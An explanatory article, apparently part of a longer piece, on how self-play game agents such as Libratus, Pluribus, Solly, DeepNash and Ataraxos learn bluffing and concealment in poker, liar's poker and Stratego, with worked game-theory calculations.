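# Bluffing, commitment and trust in self-play agents for mixed-motive games

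## Zero-sum, cooperative and mixed-motive games, and what self-play finds in them

Self-play trains a program by having it play a game with copies or earlier versions of itself. It has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. These are games of pure conflict, and *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) points out that communication has no value in them. In the board game Diplomacy, in bargaining and in repeated dilemmas, a player does better with help from others whose interests only partly match its own. In these games it matters whether a program lies, keeps its promises or punishes players who break theirs. Such conduct can emerge from self-play without anyone programming it. It depends on the game's payoffs and on the quantity that training increases, and game theory has terms for both.

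### Three kinds of game

A game here consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and the numerical payoff each player receives for every combination of actions. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 research agenda, arranges games on a scale by how the players' payoffs move in relation to each other. Pure conflict is at one end, pure common interest is at the other, and mixed-motive games occupy the broad middle.

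In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other side's loss. The smallest standard example is matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and the row player wins if the coins match. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same payoff. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, use a two-action version in which players only need to choose the same action.

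| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a mixed-motive game the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they have a common interest. Yet each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The conflict is milder in some other mixed-motive games. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of a football team whose players each earn a bonus for scoring. They all want the team to win, but each would also like to be the one who shoots.

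Games of pure conflict are rarer than their prominence in AI research suggests. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) finds that players have some common interest in the overwhelming majority of games, even those with only two players and two actions each. Adding a third player almost always creates more common interest, because two of the players can then gain by working together against the third.

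### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

A policy gives an agent's probability of taking each action in each situation. If it randomises, game theorists call it a mixed strategy. In games with hidden information, a player does not know something that affects the result, such as an opponent's cards or the move an opponent is choosing at the same moment. The player's policy can depend only on what the player has seen. A poker player with a pair of kings must use the same probabilities whether the opponent holds aces or nothing, because the player cannot tell the two cases apart.

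A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected payoff against the fixed policies of everyone else. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone, which means that every policy in the set is a best response to the rest. In symbols, let Vᵢ(π) be player i's expected payoff when the players use the policies π, and let π₋ᵢ stand for the policies of everyone but i. Then π is a Nash equilibrium if

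Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative policy πᵢ′.

The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one equilibrium, mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in fixed actions, because the loser could always have won by showing the other side of the coin. In its only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. The cooperative game has an equilibrium at *a* and another at *b*, and nothing in the payoffs favours either.

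### One round of self-play

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses regret matching inside a larger system, but the method is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose two copies of a learner play matching pennies, each starting with equal probabilities for heads and tails. The row copy draws heads, the column copy draws tails, and the row copy loses 1.

Each copy now scores all its actions, including the one it did not take. The score is what the action would have earned against the other copy's actual move, minus what the current policy earns against that move on average. For the row copy, tails would have won 1 and heads lost 1, against an average of 0, so tails scores +1 and heads −1. The copy adds these scores to running totals, called "regrets". In the next round it plays each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals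 as zero. The row copy therefore plays tails with certainty in the second round, and so does the column copy, which won the first round with tails. Both show tails, so the row copy wins. The column copy's totals for heads and tails are now both +1, so it goes back to playing each half the time. Training repeats this loop many thousands of times.

Larger games have too many situations for a list of totals, so a neural network produces the probabilities instead. Training adjusts the network so that actions with better results become more likely. Often a single network plays every seat. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that in a symmetric two-player game, this only requires swapping the two sides' positions in the input before the network moves for the second player.

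The training objective is the quantity that training increases, including the reward and any penalty added to it. It can be as simple as a reward for winning. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used only that reward to train an agent for a strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Such an objective has no term for honesty or humanlike play.

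The choice of objective can also change the kind of game the copies play. In the prisoner's dilemma, each copy is normally trained to increase its own payoff, even though its opponent is a copy of itself. If the designer instead rewarded both copies with the sum of the two payoffs, each would receive 6 when both cooperated, 5 when only one did, and 2 when both defected. Cooperating would then be the better action whatever the other copy did, so the game would no longer be a dilemma.

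### What is special about two-player zero-sum games

In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, v. One player has a policy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, and the other has a policy that never concedes more than v on average. Writing u(p, q) for the first player's expected payoff when the players use policies p and q:

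max over p of (min over q of u(p, q)) = min over q of (max over p of u(p, q)) = v.

In a balanced game, where neither seat has an advantage, v is zero, and a player with such a policy cannot lose on average, even to an opponent who knows the policy in full. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this class, given enough computing power and memory. The equilibria are also interchangeable. One player's half of any equilibrium forms an equilibrium with the other player's half of any other, so two programs can train separately, meet for the first time, and each still get at least what the theorem guarantees.

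A policy that nobody can beat on average need not win the most from weak players. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads half the time earns zero on average against an opponent who always shows heads, while a player who noticed the habit would win every round.

Not every form of self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium. The obvious method is to train a best response to the opponent's latest policy, then a best response to that, and so on. If the sequence converges, the result is a Nash equilibrium, but *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) shows that it may not converge. In matching pennies, it cycles through the four cells of the payoff matrix forever.

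Older methods in game theory fix this by averaging. In fictitious play, each player responds to the opponent's whole record instead of the latest move. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, ran it on matching pennies for 20,000 steps, after which each player had shown heads 50.25 per cent of the time, very close to the equilibrium. Although the average converges, the latest policy does not. At any single step it was still one predictable action, which an informed opponent would beat every time. Designers therefore either take an average or add a term to the objective that damps the cycling. Straka and colleagues found that a running average of their network's weights played better than the latest weights. Averaging weights is different from averaging policies, however, and the classical theorems do not cover it.

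### Many equilibria

The guarantee no longer holds with more players or some shared interest. In the cooperative game above, one run of self-play may settle on *a* and another on *b*. Players from the same run score a perfect 1 together, but if a player from one run is paired with a player from the other, both score 0. More self-play would not help, because each already plays perfectly with the partners it trained with.

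Some equilibria are also better for the players than others. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, a player who hunts hare gets 3 regardless, and a player who hunts stag alone gets 1. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag or for both to hunt hare. Garrido-Merchán calculated where learners end up if they revise their choices one at a time and occasionally make mistakes. With a lot of noise, they spent 43 per cent of the time both hunting hare and 26 per cent both hunting stag. With very little noise, they spent 99.995 per cent of the time both hunting hare, the worse outcome for both, because a partner's mistake lowers a stag hunter's payoff from 4 to 1 but leaves a hare hunter's at 3. This result covers one learning rule in one game and does not generalise to all self-play. When Garrido-Merchán ran fictitious play on a cooperative game with a payoff of 3 for matching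 on one action and 1 for matching on the other, both players went straight to the better action. Which equilibrium self-play finds depends on the payoffs, the starting point and the learning rule.

A third player introduces a different weakness, because a Nash equilibrium rules out gains by one player acting alone but not by two acting together. MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with a game they call Offense-Defense. Players 1 and 2 may each attack the other or attack player 0, who may defend or relax. If 1 and 2 attack each other, their attacks cancel, player 0 can safely relax, and all three get nothing. This is an equilibrium, since an attacker who switched to player 0 alone would gain from player 0 exactly what it lost to the other attacker. But if both switch at once, they both profit and player 0 loses to each of them. Player 0's policy was a best response throughout training, yet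 it doesn't protect against the two attacking together.

Self-play sometimes works well even without a guarantee. It produced a program that beat professionals at six-player poker. MacQueen and Wright's experiments on a small version of poker suggest one reason is that the part of the game self-play explores is close to a collection of separate two-player games. The more a game depends on alliances, the less one should expect this to hold.

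### Where poker, Stratego, Hanabi and Diplomacy stand

Heads-up (two-player) poker and Stratego, a two-player board game in which each side hides the ranks of its pieces, are zero-sum games with hidden information. They are purely competitive, so misleading an opponent harms no common interest. Hanabi, by contrast, is a fully cooperative card game. The players share one score and each sees everyone's cards except their own, so success depends on shared conventions for giving hints.

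Diplomacy lies between them. Seven players each command one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player may keep one army or fleet for each centre they control. The first to hold 18 wins, though the survivors may instead agree to a draw. Before each turn the players talk, usually in private. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), they may say anything, and nothing they say or sign binds them. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. All units are equally strong, so a unit needs support from another to dislodge an opponent. The supporting unit gives up its own move to add its strength to the other's. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), a player may support another player's unit, even without that player's consent. The only element of chance is the random assignment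 of countries.

In Diplomacy, no two of the seven players have completely opposed interests, because both can gain at the others' expense. Some researchers still call the game zero-sum, since only one player can win and the total score is fixed. A common way to score a draw divides the square of each player's number of centres by the sum of everyone's squares. Suppose three players remain, with 10, 10 and 14 centres. If the two smaller powers each take one centre from the largest, their scores rise from about 0.25 to 0.31 each, and the largest power's falls from 0.49 to 0.37. Neither could easily do this without the other's support, but either could promise support and then attack its partner. In one of the rulebook's worked examples, Russia falsely tells Germany that the Russian army in Prussia will leave, then orders it to stay, and two German moves fail as a result.

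Researchers study Diplomacy in two main forms. Full-press Diplomacy allows private conversation, while no-press Diplomacy allows no messages, so players can signal only through their moves. Bakhtin and colleagues reported in 2021 that their self-play method, which used no human data, reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of no-press Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, the method produced an agent that did well among copies of itself but poorly when the other six players were agents built from human play.

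## Why a poker program trained only to win learns to bluff

A player who bluffs has a weak hidden position but takes an action that usually comes from a strong one. In poker, that means betting with a hand that would probably lose if the players showed their cards. The best poker programs bluff often, although they are trained only to win chips and their programmers wrote no rule about bluffing. The game's payoffs are enough to produce bluffing, and a three-card version of poker shows how.

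### Kuhn poker

The mathematician Harold Kuhn invented the game and solved it completely in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950). Two players each put one chip, the ante, into the pot. Each receives one card from a pack containing only a jack, a queen and a king, and the third card stays hidden. The first player may bet one more chip or check (pass without betting). After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet may call by matching it, or fold and lose the ante. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player therefore wins or loses two chips when someone calls a bet, and one chip otherwise.

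Neither player should call with the jack, which cannot win, or fold the king, which cannot lose. Neither should bet the queen, because an opponent with the jack would fold and one with the king would call. The remaining questions are how often the first player should bet the jack and the king, how often the second player should bet the jack after a check, and how often a player with the queen should call.

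If the first player bet every king and no jacks, a second player holding the queen would fold to every bet, and the king would win nothing beyond the ante. But if queens always fold, the first player gains by betting the jack as well. In equilibrium, the betting rates leave the queen with nothing to gain from either answer. Let *a* be the probability that the first player bets the jack and *k* the probability of betting the king. Folding the queen loses 1. Calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king, so the two choices are equally good when

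(2a − 2k) / (a + k) = −1, which gives k = 3a.

The first player must bet the king three times as often as the jack. Since *k* cannot exceed 1, *a* can be anything from 0 to 1/3.

The queen's calling rate, *c*, has to leave the first player's jack in the same position. Checking the jack always loses 1. If the first player bets it, a king calls and wins 2, while a queen calls with probability *c* and otherwise folds. The average result is

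½ × (−2) + ½ × [−2c + (1 − c)] = −1 + (1 − 3c)/2.

This equals −1 when *c* is 1/3. The same kind of calculation shows that the second player should bet the jack one time in three after a check, and that a first player who has checked the queen should call a bet with probability *a* + 1/3.

Averaging over the six possible deals gives the value of the game. The table uses the solution with *a* = 0, in which the first player always checks.

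| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, and dividing by six gives −1/18 of a chip per hand. Every other permitted value of *a* gives the same figure.

The first player can thus avoid bluffing without doing worse on average, but only if it never opens with the king either. The second player's only equilibrium policy, however, bluffs with a third of its jacks. If the second player could never bet the jack, the first player could safely fold the queen to every bet. Under Kuhn's payoff table, the second player would then lose 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, even with the best possible play, instead of winning 1/18.

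Bluffing also disappears if the payoffs change enough. Kuhn varied the size of the bet and found that, once it reaches twice the ante, the game has a solution in which nobody bluffs. If the second player holds the jack and the first player checks, a two-chip bluff wins 1 chip when the opponent folds the queen and loses 3 chips when the opponent has the king. Even if the opponent always folded the queen, the bluff would lose 1 chip on average, the same as checking.

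### How many bets should be bluffs

A similar calculation applies to the last round of betting in ordinary poker. In *The Endgame in Poker*, Ferguson and Ferguson analyse a case where one player knows whether their hand is a winner, and the other has a hand that can beat only a bluff. The pot contains P chips and the bet is B. They solve it with what they call the indifference principle: when an opponent mixes two actions in equilibrium, a player chooses probabilities that make those actions equally good for the opponent.

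Let *x* be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins the pot and the bet, P + B, against a bluff and loses B otherwise. Calling and folding are equally good when

x(P + B) = (1 − x)B, which gives x = B / (P + 2B).

Now let *c* be the probability of a call. A bluff wins P if the opponent folds and loses B if the opponent calls. Bluffing and giving up are equally good when

(1 − c)P = cB, which gives c = P / (P + B).

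For a bet the size of the pot, a third of the bets should be bluffs and the opponent should call half the time. If the pot is 100 chips and one bet in three is a bluff, a player who calls all three bets loses 100 twice and wins 200 once, and so breaks even. A bluffer wins 100 when the opponent folds and loses 100 when the opponent calls, so bluffing also breaks even if the opponent calls half the time.

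Bluffing is profitable because it leads opponents to call bets made with strong hands. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the example of a player who has the winning hand a quarter of the time and should bluff with one in six of the others. Without bluffs, the opponent would fold to every bet, and the player would win an average of 25 chips from the 100-chip pot. With the right number of bluffs, the average rises to 37.5. A player who has the winning hand at least two-thirds of the time can do even better by betting every hand, since the opponent should then always fold to a pot-sized bet.

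Larger bets require more bluffs. If the bet is twice the pot, two-fifths of the bets should be bluffs and the opponent should call only a third of the time. More betting rounds also mean more early bluffs. With two rounds of pot-sized bets and the same one-in-four chance of a winner, under Ferguson and Ferguson's formulas the player bets five-twelfths of the losing hands in the first round. If the opponent calls, the player bets again with two-fifths of those hands, or one-sixth of all losing hands, and gives up on the rest.

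### How self-play finds the bluffing rate

A program can compute an equilibrium by self-play, without these equations. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced one way to do this, counterfactual regret minimisation, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. The method extends the regret matching described above for matching pennies to games with several moves and hidden cards.

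The program keeps a separate set of totals for each decision a player can tell apart from the others. In Kuhn poker there are twelve, such as "holding the jack, before anyone has bet". Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, set out a simple version that repeats these steps:

1. Deal the cards and follow every sequence of bets, checks, calls and folds that could come next. Both copies start by choosing each action half the time.
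2. At each decision, calculate what each action would earn if the player always took it there and all other play stayed the same. Subtract what the current policy earns at that decision.
3. Multiply the difference by the probability that the opponent's choices would lead to this decision. Leave out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to get there. This is why the regret is "counterfactual".
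4. Add the result to the action's running total, and use the totals to set the next round's probabilities, as in regret matching.
5. After many rounds, return the average of all the policies used, weighting each by how often the player's own choices led to the decision.

For an action *y* at a decision *I*, the running total after T rounds is

R(I, y) = sum over t from 1 to T of wₜ(I) × [vₜ(I, y) − vₜ(I)],

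where wₜ(I) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to *I* in round *t*. The other two terms are the payoff from always choosing *y* there and the payoff from the current policy.

To see how this produces bluffs, suppose the first player always bets the king but starts out never betting the jack, and the second player starts out always folding the queen. From the formulas above, betting the jack earns (1 − 3c)/2 more than checking it. For the second player's queen, calling earns (3a − 1)/2 more than folding, weighted by how often the second player faces a bet. The table gives both differences for the extreme policies and for the equilibrium.

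| First player bluffs with the jack | Second player calls with the queen | Gain from bluffing | Gain from calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Always | Never | +1/2 | +1 |
| Always | Always | −1 | +1 |
| Never | Always | −1 | −1/2 |
| 1/3 of the time | 1/3 of the time | 0 | 0 |

At the start, each jack the program is dealt adds to its regret for not betting, so the bluffing rate rises from zero. Once the bluffing rate passes one-third, calling becomes profitable, and the other copy begins to call with the queen. When the calling rate also passes one-third, bluffs start to lose chips, so regret for not checking builds up and the bluffing rate falls. Once the bluffing rate is below one-third, calls lose chips again and the calling rate falls too.

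As in fictitious play, the two rates keep circling while their averages approach one-third. If the program also adjusts how often it bets the king, the average approaches one of the solutions with k = 3a. The calculation treats a bluff the same way as any other bet.

### Libratus against four professionals

Texas hold'em has the same structure on a much larger scale. Each player has two private cards and shares up to five public ones, and there are four rounds of betting. In the no-limit form, a player may bet any amount up to everything they have. The two-player version has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for a table of totals.

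Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, instead simplified the game by grouping similar hands and bet sizes. It computed a policy for the whole simplified game by self-play, using a form of counterfactual regret minimisation that samples part of the game in each iteration. During a match, it worked out a more detailed policy for the later betting rounds as it reached them. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), report that these methods used no human games or expert knowledge of poker.

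In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, four specialists in two-player poker. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes. The p-value was 0.0002, treating the hands as independent, and Libratus finished ahead of each opponent individually. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports a total lead of $1,766,250 in chips.

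Noam Brown, one of the two developers, later recalled that the poker community reacted with "surprise and shock". In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), he singled out the program's overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. Human players usually size their bets in relation to the pot, and an overbet left them wondering whether Libratus was bluffing. Brown sees an opponent's struggle with a decision as a sign of good poker. Ferguson and Ferguson's model suggests why Libratus overbet and why its opponents struggled. A player who holds either a certain winner or nothing earns more by betting larger amounts, provided the right share of those bets are bluffs. Calling and folding are then equally good for the opponent on average.

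Professionals have since changed how they prepare, and Brown says that using bots as training tools is a big industry. Programs in the same line as Libratus have continued to improve. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) introduces a way to test poker agents against one of the newest, GTO Wizard. According to *PokerSkill* (2026), GTO Wizard beat Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, by 194 ± 41 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

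### Six players and no guarantee

The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not hold in six-player poker. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates this with a game in which players pick points on a ring and try to stay far apart. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each player picks a point from a different equilibrium, they may end up close together. Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up equilibrium as their goal for the six-player game and aimed for a program that consistently beat strong humans.

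The poker program Pluribus learned its basic policy from self-play in eight days on a 64-core server, for an estimated $144. During play, it searched for improvements to that policy from the second betting round onward. In one experiment, five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13, played 10,000 hands with one copy of Pluribus. In another, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, who co-wrote *The Endgame in Poker*, each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies.

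| Experiment | Hands | Pluribus's winnings per hand, in thousandths of a big blind | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five Pluribuses, one professional | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |

These figures include a statistical correction that removes some of the luck, but the evidence is still weaker than for Libratus. A two-sided 95 per cent interval for the first experiment runs from about −1 to 97, and Ferguson's individual loss was not statistically significant.

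Pluribus bluffed in these games, and Carnegie Mellon University published a clip of a "massive bluff" that worked against professionals, though one clip is little evidence of how often such bets succeed. When Pluribus used search to make a decision, it first calculated how it would act with every hand it could hold, given its play so far, and then took the action calculated for its actual hand. If it bet only with its best hands, opponents could fold whenever it bet, so the calculated strategy also included bets with weaker ones.

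Self-play could succeed at six-player poker without a guarantee partly because the game offers few chances to cooperate. Players cannot trade or make agreements, and the rules forbid collusion. Most players also fold early, leaving two to contest the pot, which fits MacQueen and Wright's explanation. The copies of Pluribus could not deliberately collude either, since they had no information about who their opponents were and did not adapt to them. In the five-human experiment, Brown and Sandholm paid the professionals according to their individual results, so the experiment did not test whether Pluribus could withstand several opponents working together.

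### Liar's poker, where nobody drops out

Brown told Scientific American (*Humans Fold*) that six-player poker was the "final milestone" and that it was time to move on from poker. But if most hands come down to two players, we can learn little from the result about games in which everyone stays involved. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with liar's poker, a game Wall Street traders made famous in the 1980s.

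Each player has a private row of digits, originally the serial number on a banknote. A bid of "four 2s" is a claim that all the rows together contain at least four 2s. The next player must raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone else challenges, the bidder can let the bid stand or make one higher bid, called a rebid. If the final bid is correct, the bidder wins one unit from each opponent; if not, the bidder pays each opponent one unit. A player can bluff by bidding on a digit they barely hold, and a rebid adds to the confusion because it suggests the first bid may have been a bluff.

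Dewey and colleagues trained an agent called Solly entirely by self-play, with a method first used for the board game Stratego. They avoided counterfactual regret minimisation because the computation it needs grows quickly in long bidding games. In earlier work on the related dice game Dudo, one training round took about four and a half days for a single simulated pair of rolls with seven dice. Solly then played small versions of liar's poker against people who had played the game for high stakes on Wall Street.

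| Game | Hands | Hands Solly won | Units won per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, three digits each | 100 | 48% | −4 | 10 |
| Two players, five digits each | 100 | 55% | +10 | 10 |
| Three players, three digits each | 100 | 54% | +17 | 15 |

None of these results differs significantly from zero (p = 0.27 for the three-player game). They are consistent with Solly playing about as well as the experts, but do not show that it plays better. In the three-player game Solly rebid far more often than the humans did, in about 33 per cent of hands compared with about 8 per cent for each human. Dewey and colleagues report that it also used the rebid to bluff more than people did. Experienced players had long considered such frequent rebidding a mistake.

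Some surprising bets from self-play agents are not useful bluffs. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a poker agent that sometimes opened by betting all its chips, a move far from equilibrium play. The researchers removed most such moves by making the agent favour its most probable actions. Brown and Sandholm had tried something similar while testing Libratus, by deleting actions with very low probability. This helped against opponents that did not adapt, but made the program more predictable and so easier to exploit.

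### Does the program model and fool its opponent?

The records of Libratus and Pluribus support only a small part of the idea that a successful bluffer reads an opponent and plants a false belief. People often describe bluffing this way, and *AI Finds A Way* makes a milder version of the claim about poker programs, saying that learning the game required "(implicitly) modeling other players".

Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents' habits, so it would have treated a cautious player and a reckless one the same way after the same bets. Libratus adapted somewhat, adding detailed responses each night to some of the bet sizes its opponents had used most that day. Brown and Sandholm say that "to a first approximation" it did not exploit its opponents, since it used their bets mainly to find gaps in its own policy. They acknowledge that one form of these additions was riskier and could count as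 exploitative, and they used it only against opponents who chose the bet size in question most of the time.

Both programs did model opponents, but in a general way that required no information about a particular person. In self-play, they trained against copies of themselves that learned to exploit predictable betting. In its search, Pluribus also allowed for opponents who might switch to folding, calling or raising more often. It tracked how likely it was to have reached a situation with each possible hand, to account for what an observer could infer from its bets.

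The bluff also does not depend on a false belief about how the program plays. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker truthfully announces, "After a check, I bet every king and one jack in three." A first player holding the queen now knows that a quarter of the bets they face are bluffs. Calling wins 2 a quarter of the time and loses 2 the rest, for an average of −1, the same as folding. Knowing the policy does not help, because the card and the random choice remain secret. An opponent may still fold the better hand to a particular bluff, and whether that counts as deception depends on the definition.

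This protection depends on how closely the program approximates equilibrium. Dewey and colleagues trained new agents to exploit a frozen copy of Solly. In the two-player game with three digits each, such an agent won 12 units per 100 hands from it, with a standard error of 3. In the three-player game, where no guarantee applies even to an exact equilibrium, the exploiting agents won about 0.25 units per round, compared with about 1 unit per round against a version of Solly from early in training. These figures are lower bounds, since a better exploiter might have won more.

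## Concealing pieces through a whole game of Stratego

In Stratego, each player has 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see, and a game often lasts hundreds of moves, whereas a poker player hides two cards for a single hand. The players first arrange their pieces in secret on the four rows nearest to them, then take turns moving one piece at a time. If a piece moves onto an enemy piece's square, both players see both ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board, or both pieces leave if their ranks are equal. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag.

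A few pieces have special powers. The spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it captures the strongest piece, the 10, when it attacks it. Bombs cannot move, and only a miner can clear them. A scout, which has rank 2, can cross any number of empty squares in a straight line.

A piece's value therefore depends on what the opponent thinks it is. An unidentified scout can drive off an 8 if the opponent suspects the scout is the 10. The real 10 loses value once the opponent has identified it, because weaker pieces can then avoid it and the spy can target it. But it is hard to use a piece without revealing something about it. A piece that moves cannot be a bomb or the flag, and one that crosses several squares at once must be a scout. A piece that captures another reveals its rank, so the best move is sometimes to leave an enemy piece alone.

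The search methods that worked in poker cannot handle this much hidden information, because the computation they need grows with the number of hidden possibilities (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). Pluribus could consider every hand it might hold, because there are only 1,326 in Texas hold'em, but one player's pieces in Stratego can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways.

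### DeepNash and its bluffs

DeepMind's program DeepNash used no search. It learned to arrange and move its pieces through self-play alone, using a method called regularised Nash dynamics. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) designed the method to stop the cycling that simple self-play falls into.

Each copy starts with a reference policy. During training, a copy pays a penalty for taking an action more often than its reference policy would, and gains when its opponent does the same:

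modified payoff = game payoff − η log(π(a) / ρ(a)) + η log(π′(a′) / ρ′(a′)).

Here π(a) is the probability of the player's action under its current policy, and ρ(a) is the probability under its reference policy. The terms with primes are the opponent's, and η sets the weight of the penalty. One player gains whatever the other loses through the penalty, so the modified game is still zero-sum. Learning in this game settles at a single point instead of circling. That point is biased towards the reference policy, so the method adopts it as the new reference policy and starts again.

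Perolat and colleagues demonstrate this on matching pennies, with η set to 0.2 and both reference policies showing heads 99.9 per cent of the time. After the first round of the method, the row player shows heads 89.6 per cent of the time and the column player 26.3 per cent. Solving the same equations again gives about 47 and 39 per cent after the second round, and 48 and 50 per cent after the third. The equilibrium is 50 per cent for both.

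In April 2022 DeepNash played 50 ranked games on Gravon, a website popular with Stratego players. It won 42 and reached third place in the site's rankings. In one game it had lost a 7 and an 8, but its opponent had revealed many of their best pieces and DeepNash had revealed none of its own remaining ones. Its network estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and it won. In another, it could have captured a 6 with its 9 but gave that move zero probability, probably because the capture would have exposed the 9.

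Perolat and colleagues also describe three bluffs. In the first, which they call a "positive bluff", DeepNash chased an 8 with an unidentified scout, as if the scout were the 10. The opponent brought up its spy to capture the supposed 10 and lost the spy. This is like betting on a weak poker hand. In the second, a "negative bluff", DeepNash moved its hidden 10 as if it were a weaker piece, and the opponent lost an 8 by attacking it. Poker players call this slow-playing. In the third, DeepNash moved a scout towards the opponent's 10 as if the scout were the spy, which helped DeepNash capture a 5 a few moves later.

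Before these examples, Perolat and colleagues explain that they use words such as "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, because a human observer might naturally see the play that way. This caution is justified because DeepNash was trained only to find an equilibrium and had no separate component for estimating the opponent's pieces, let alone the opponent's beliefs. We can also only guess what the opponents thought from their moves, and three selected positions cannot show how often DeepNash bluffed or how often its bluffs failed.

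The Gravon result was weaker evidence of expert play than it seemed. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left the site by then, and only 25 players appear in its final ranking for 2022. DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses specific to programs. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

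### Ataraxos: large steps first, small steps later

Sokota and colleagues first described their program, Ataraxos, in 2025 and published a revised account in *Nature* in 2026. Ataraxos also learns by self-play with a penalty, but its reference policy never changes. For moves, that policy picks a movable piece at random and then one of the piece's legal moves at random. Early in training, the penalty is strong and each update to the network can be large. The penalty and the size of the updates later shrink together.

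A simplified model of matching pennies shows why they need to. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts by which the row and column players' probabilities of heads exceed one half. The row player gains from showing heads more often when *y* is positive, and the column player gains from showing heads less often when *x* is positive. Suppose both adjust at once in steps of size *s*, while a penalty of weight α pulls each of them back towards one half. After one step,

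x′ = x + s(y − αx) and y′ = y − s(x + αy).

Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², by

(1 − sα)² + s².

Without a penalty, this factor is 1 + s², so the players spiral away from equilibrium however small the step size *s* is. With a penalty of weight α, they spiral inwards as long as *s* is less than 2α / (1 + α²). This limit is 0.8 for a weight of 0.5, but only about 0.2 for a weight of 0.1.

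A strong penalty therefore makes large, fast updates safe. But the penalty has to weaken during training, because most games have a less random equilibrium than matching pennies, and a strong penalty would keep the policy from reaching it. As the penalty weakens, the updates must get smaller. In Sokota and colleagues' schedule for the network that chooses moves, the penalty's weight fell from 0.05 to about 0.002 over about 42,000 rounds of training. The learning rate, which scales each update, fell to a twentieth of its starting value.

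How quickly the penalty is weakened also affects concealment. When Sokota and colleagues weakened it too quickly, the program improved fast at first but lost most of its randomness. After that, it could learn little more and was often easy to exploit.

### Guessing the opponent's pieces

After self-play, Ataraxos trains a second network, the belief network, on games between copies of the final policy. The hidden pieces' true ranks are recorded in these games, so the network can learn to predict them from what a player would have seen. It predicts the ranks one piece at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so that the complete arrangement is consistent.

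During a match, Ataraxos uses these guesses to improve its policy for the move it is about to make. If it has 20 legal moves, it samples about 50 arrangements of the opponent's pieces. It tries each move against each arrangement, plays on to a depth of 40 moves with its own policy on both sides, and averages the network's estimates of the result. It then performs one more update of the kind used in training, for this decision only. The new probability of each move is proportional to

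[e^q × ρ^α × π^β]^(1/(α + β)),

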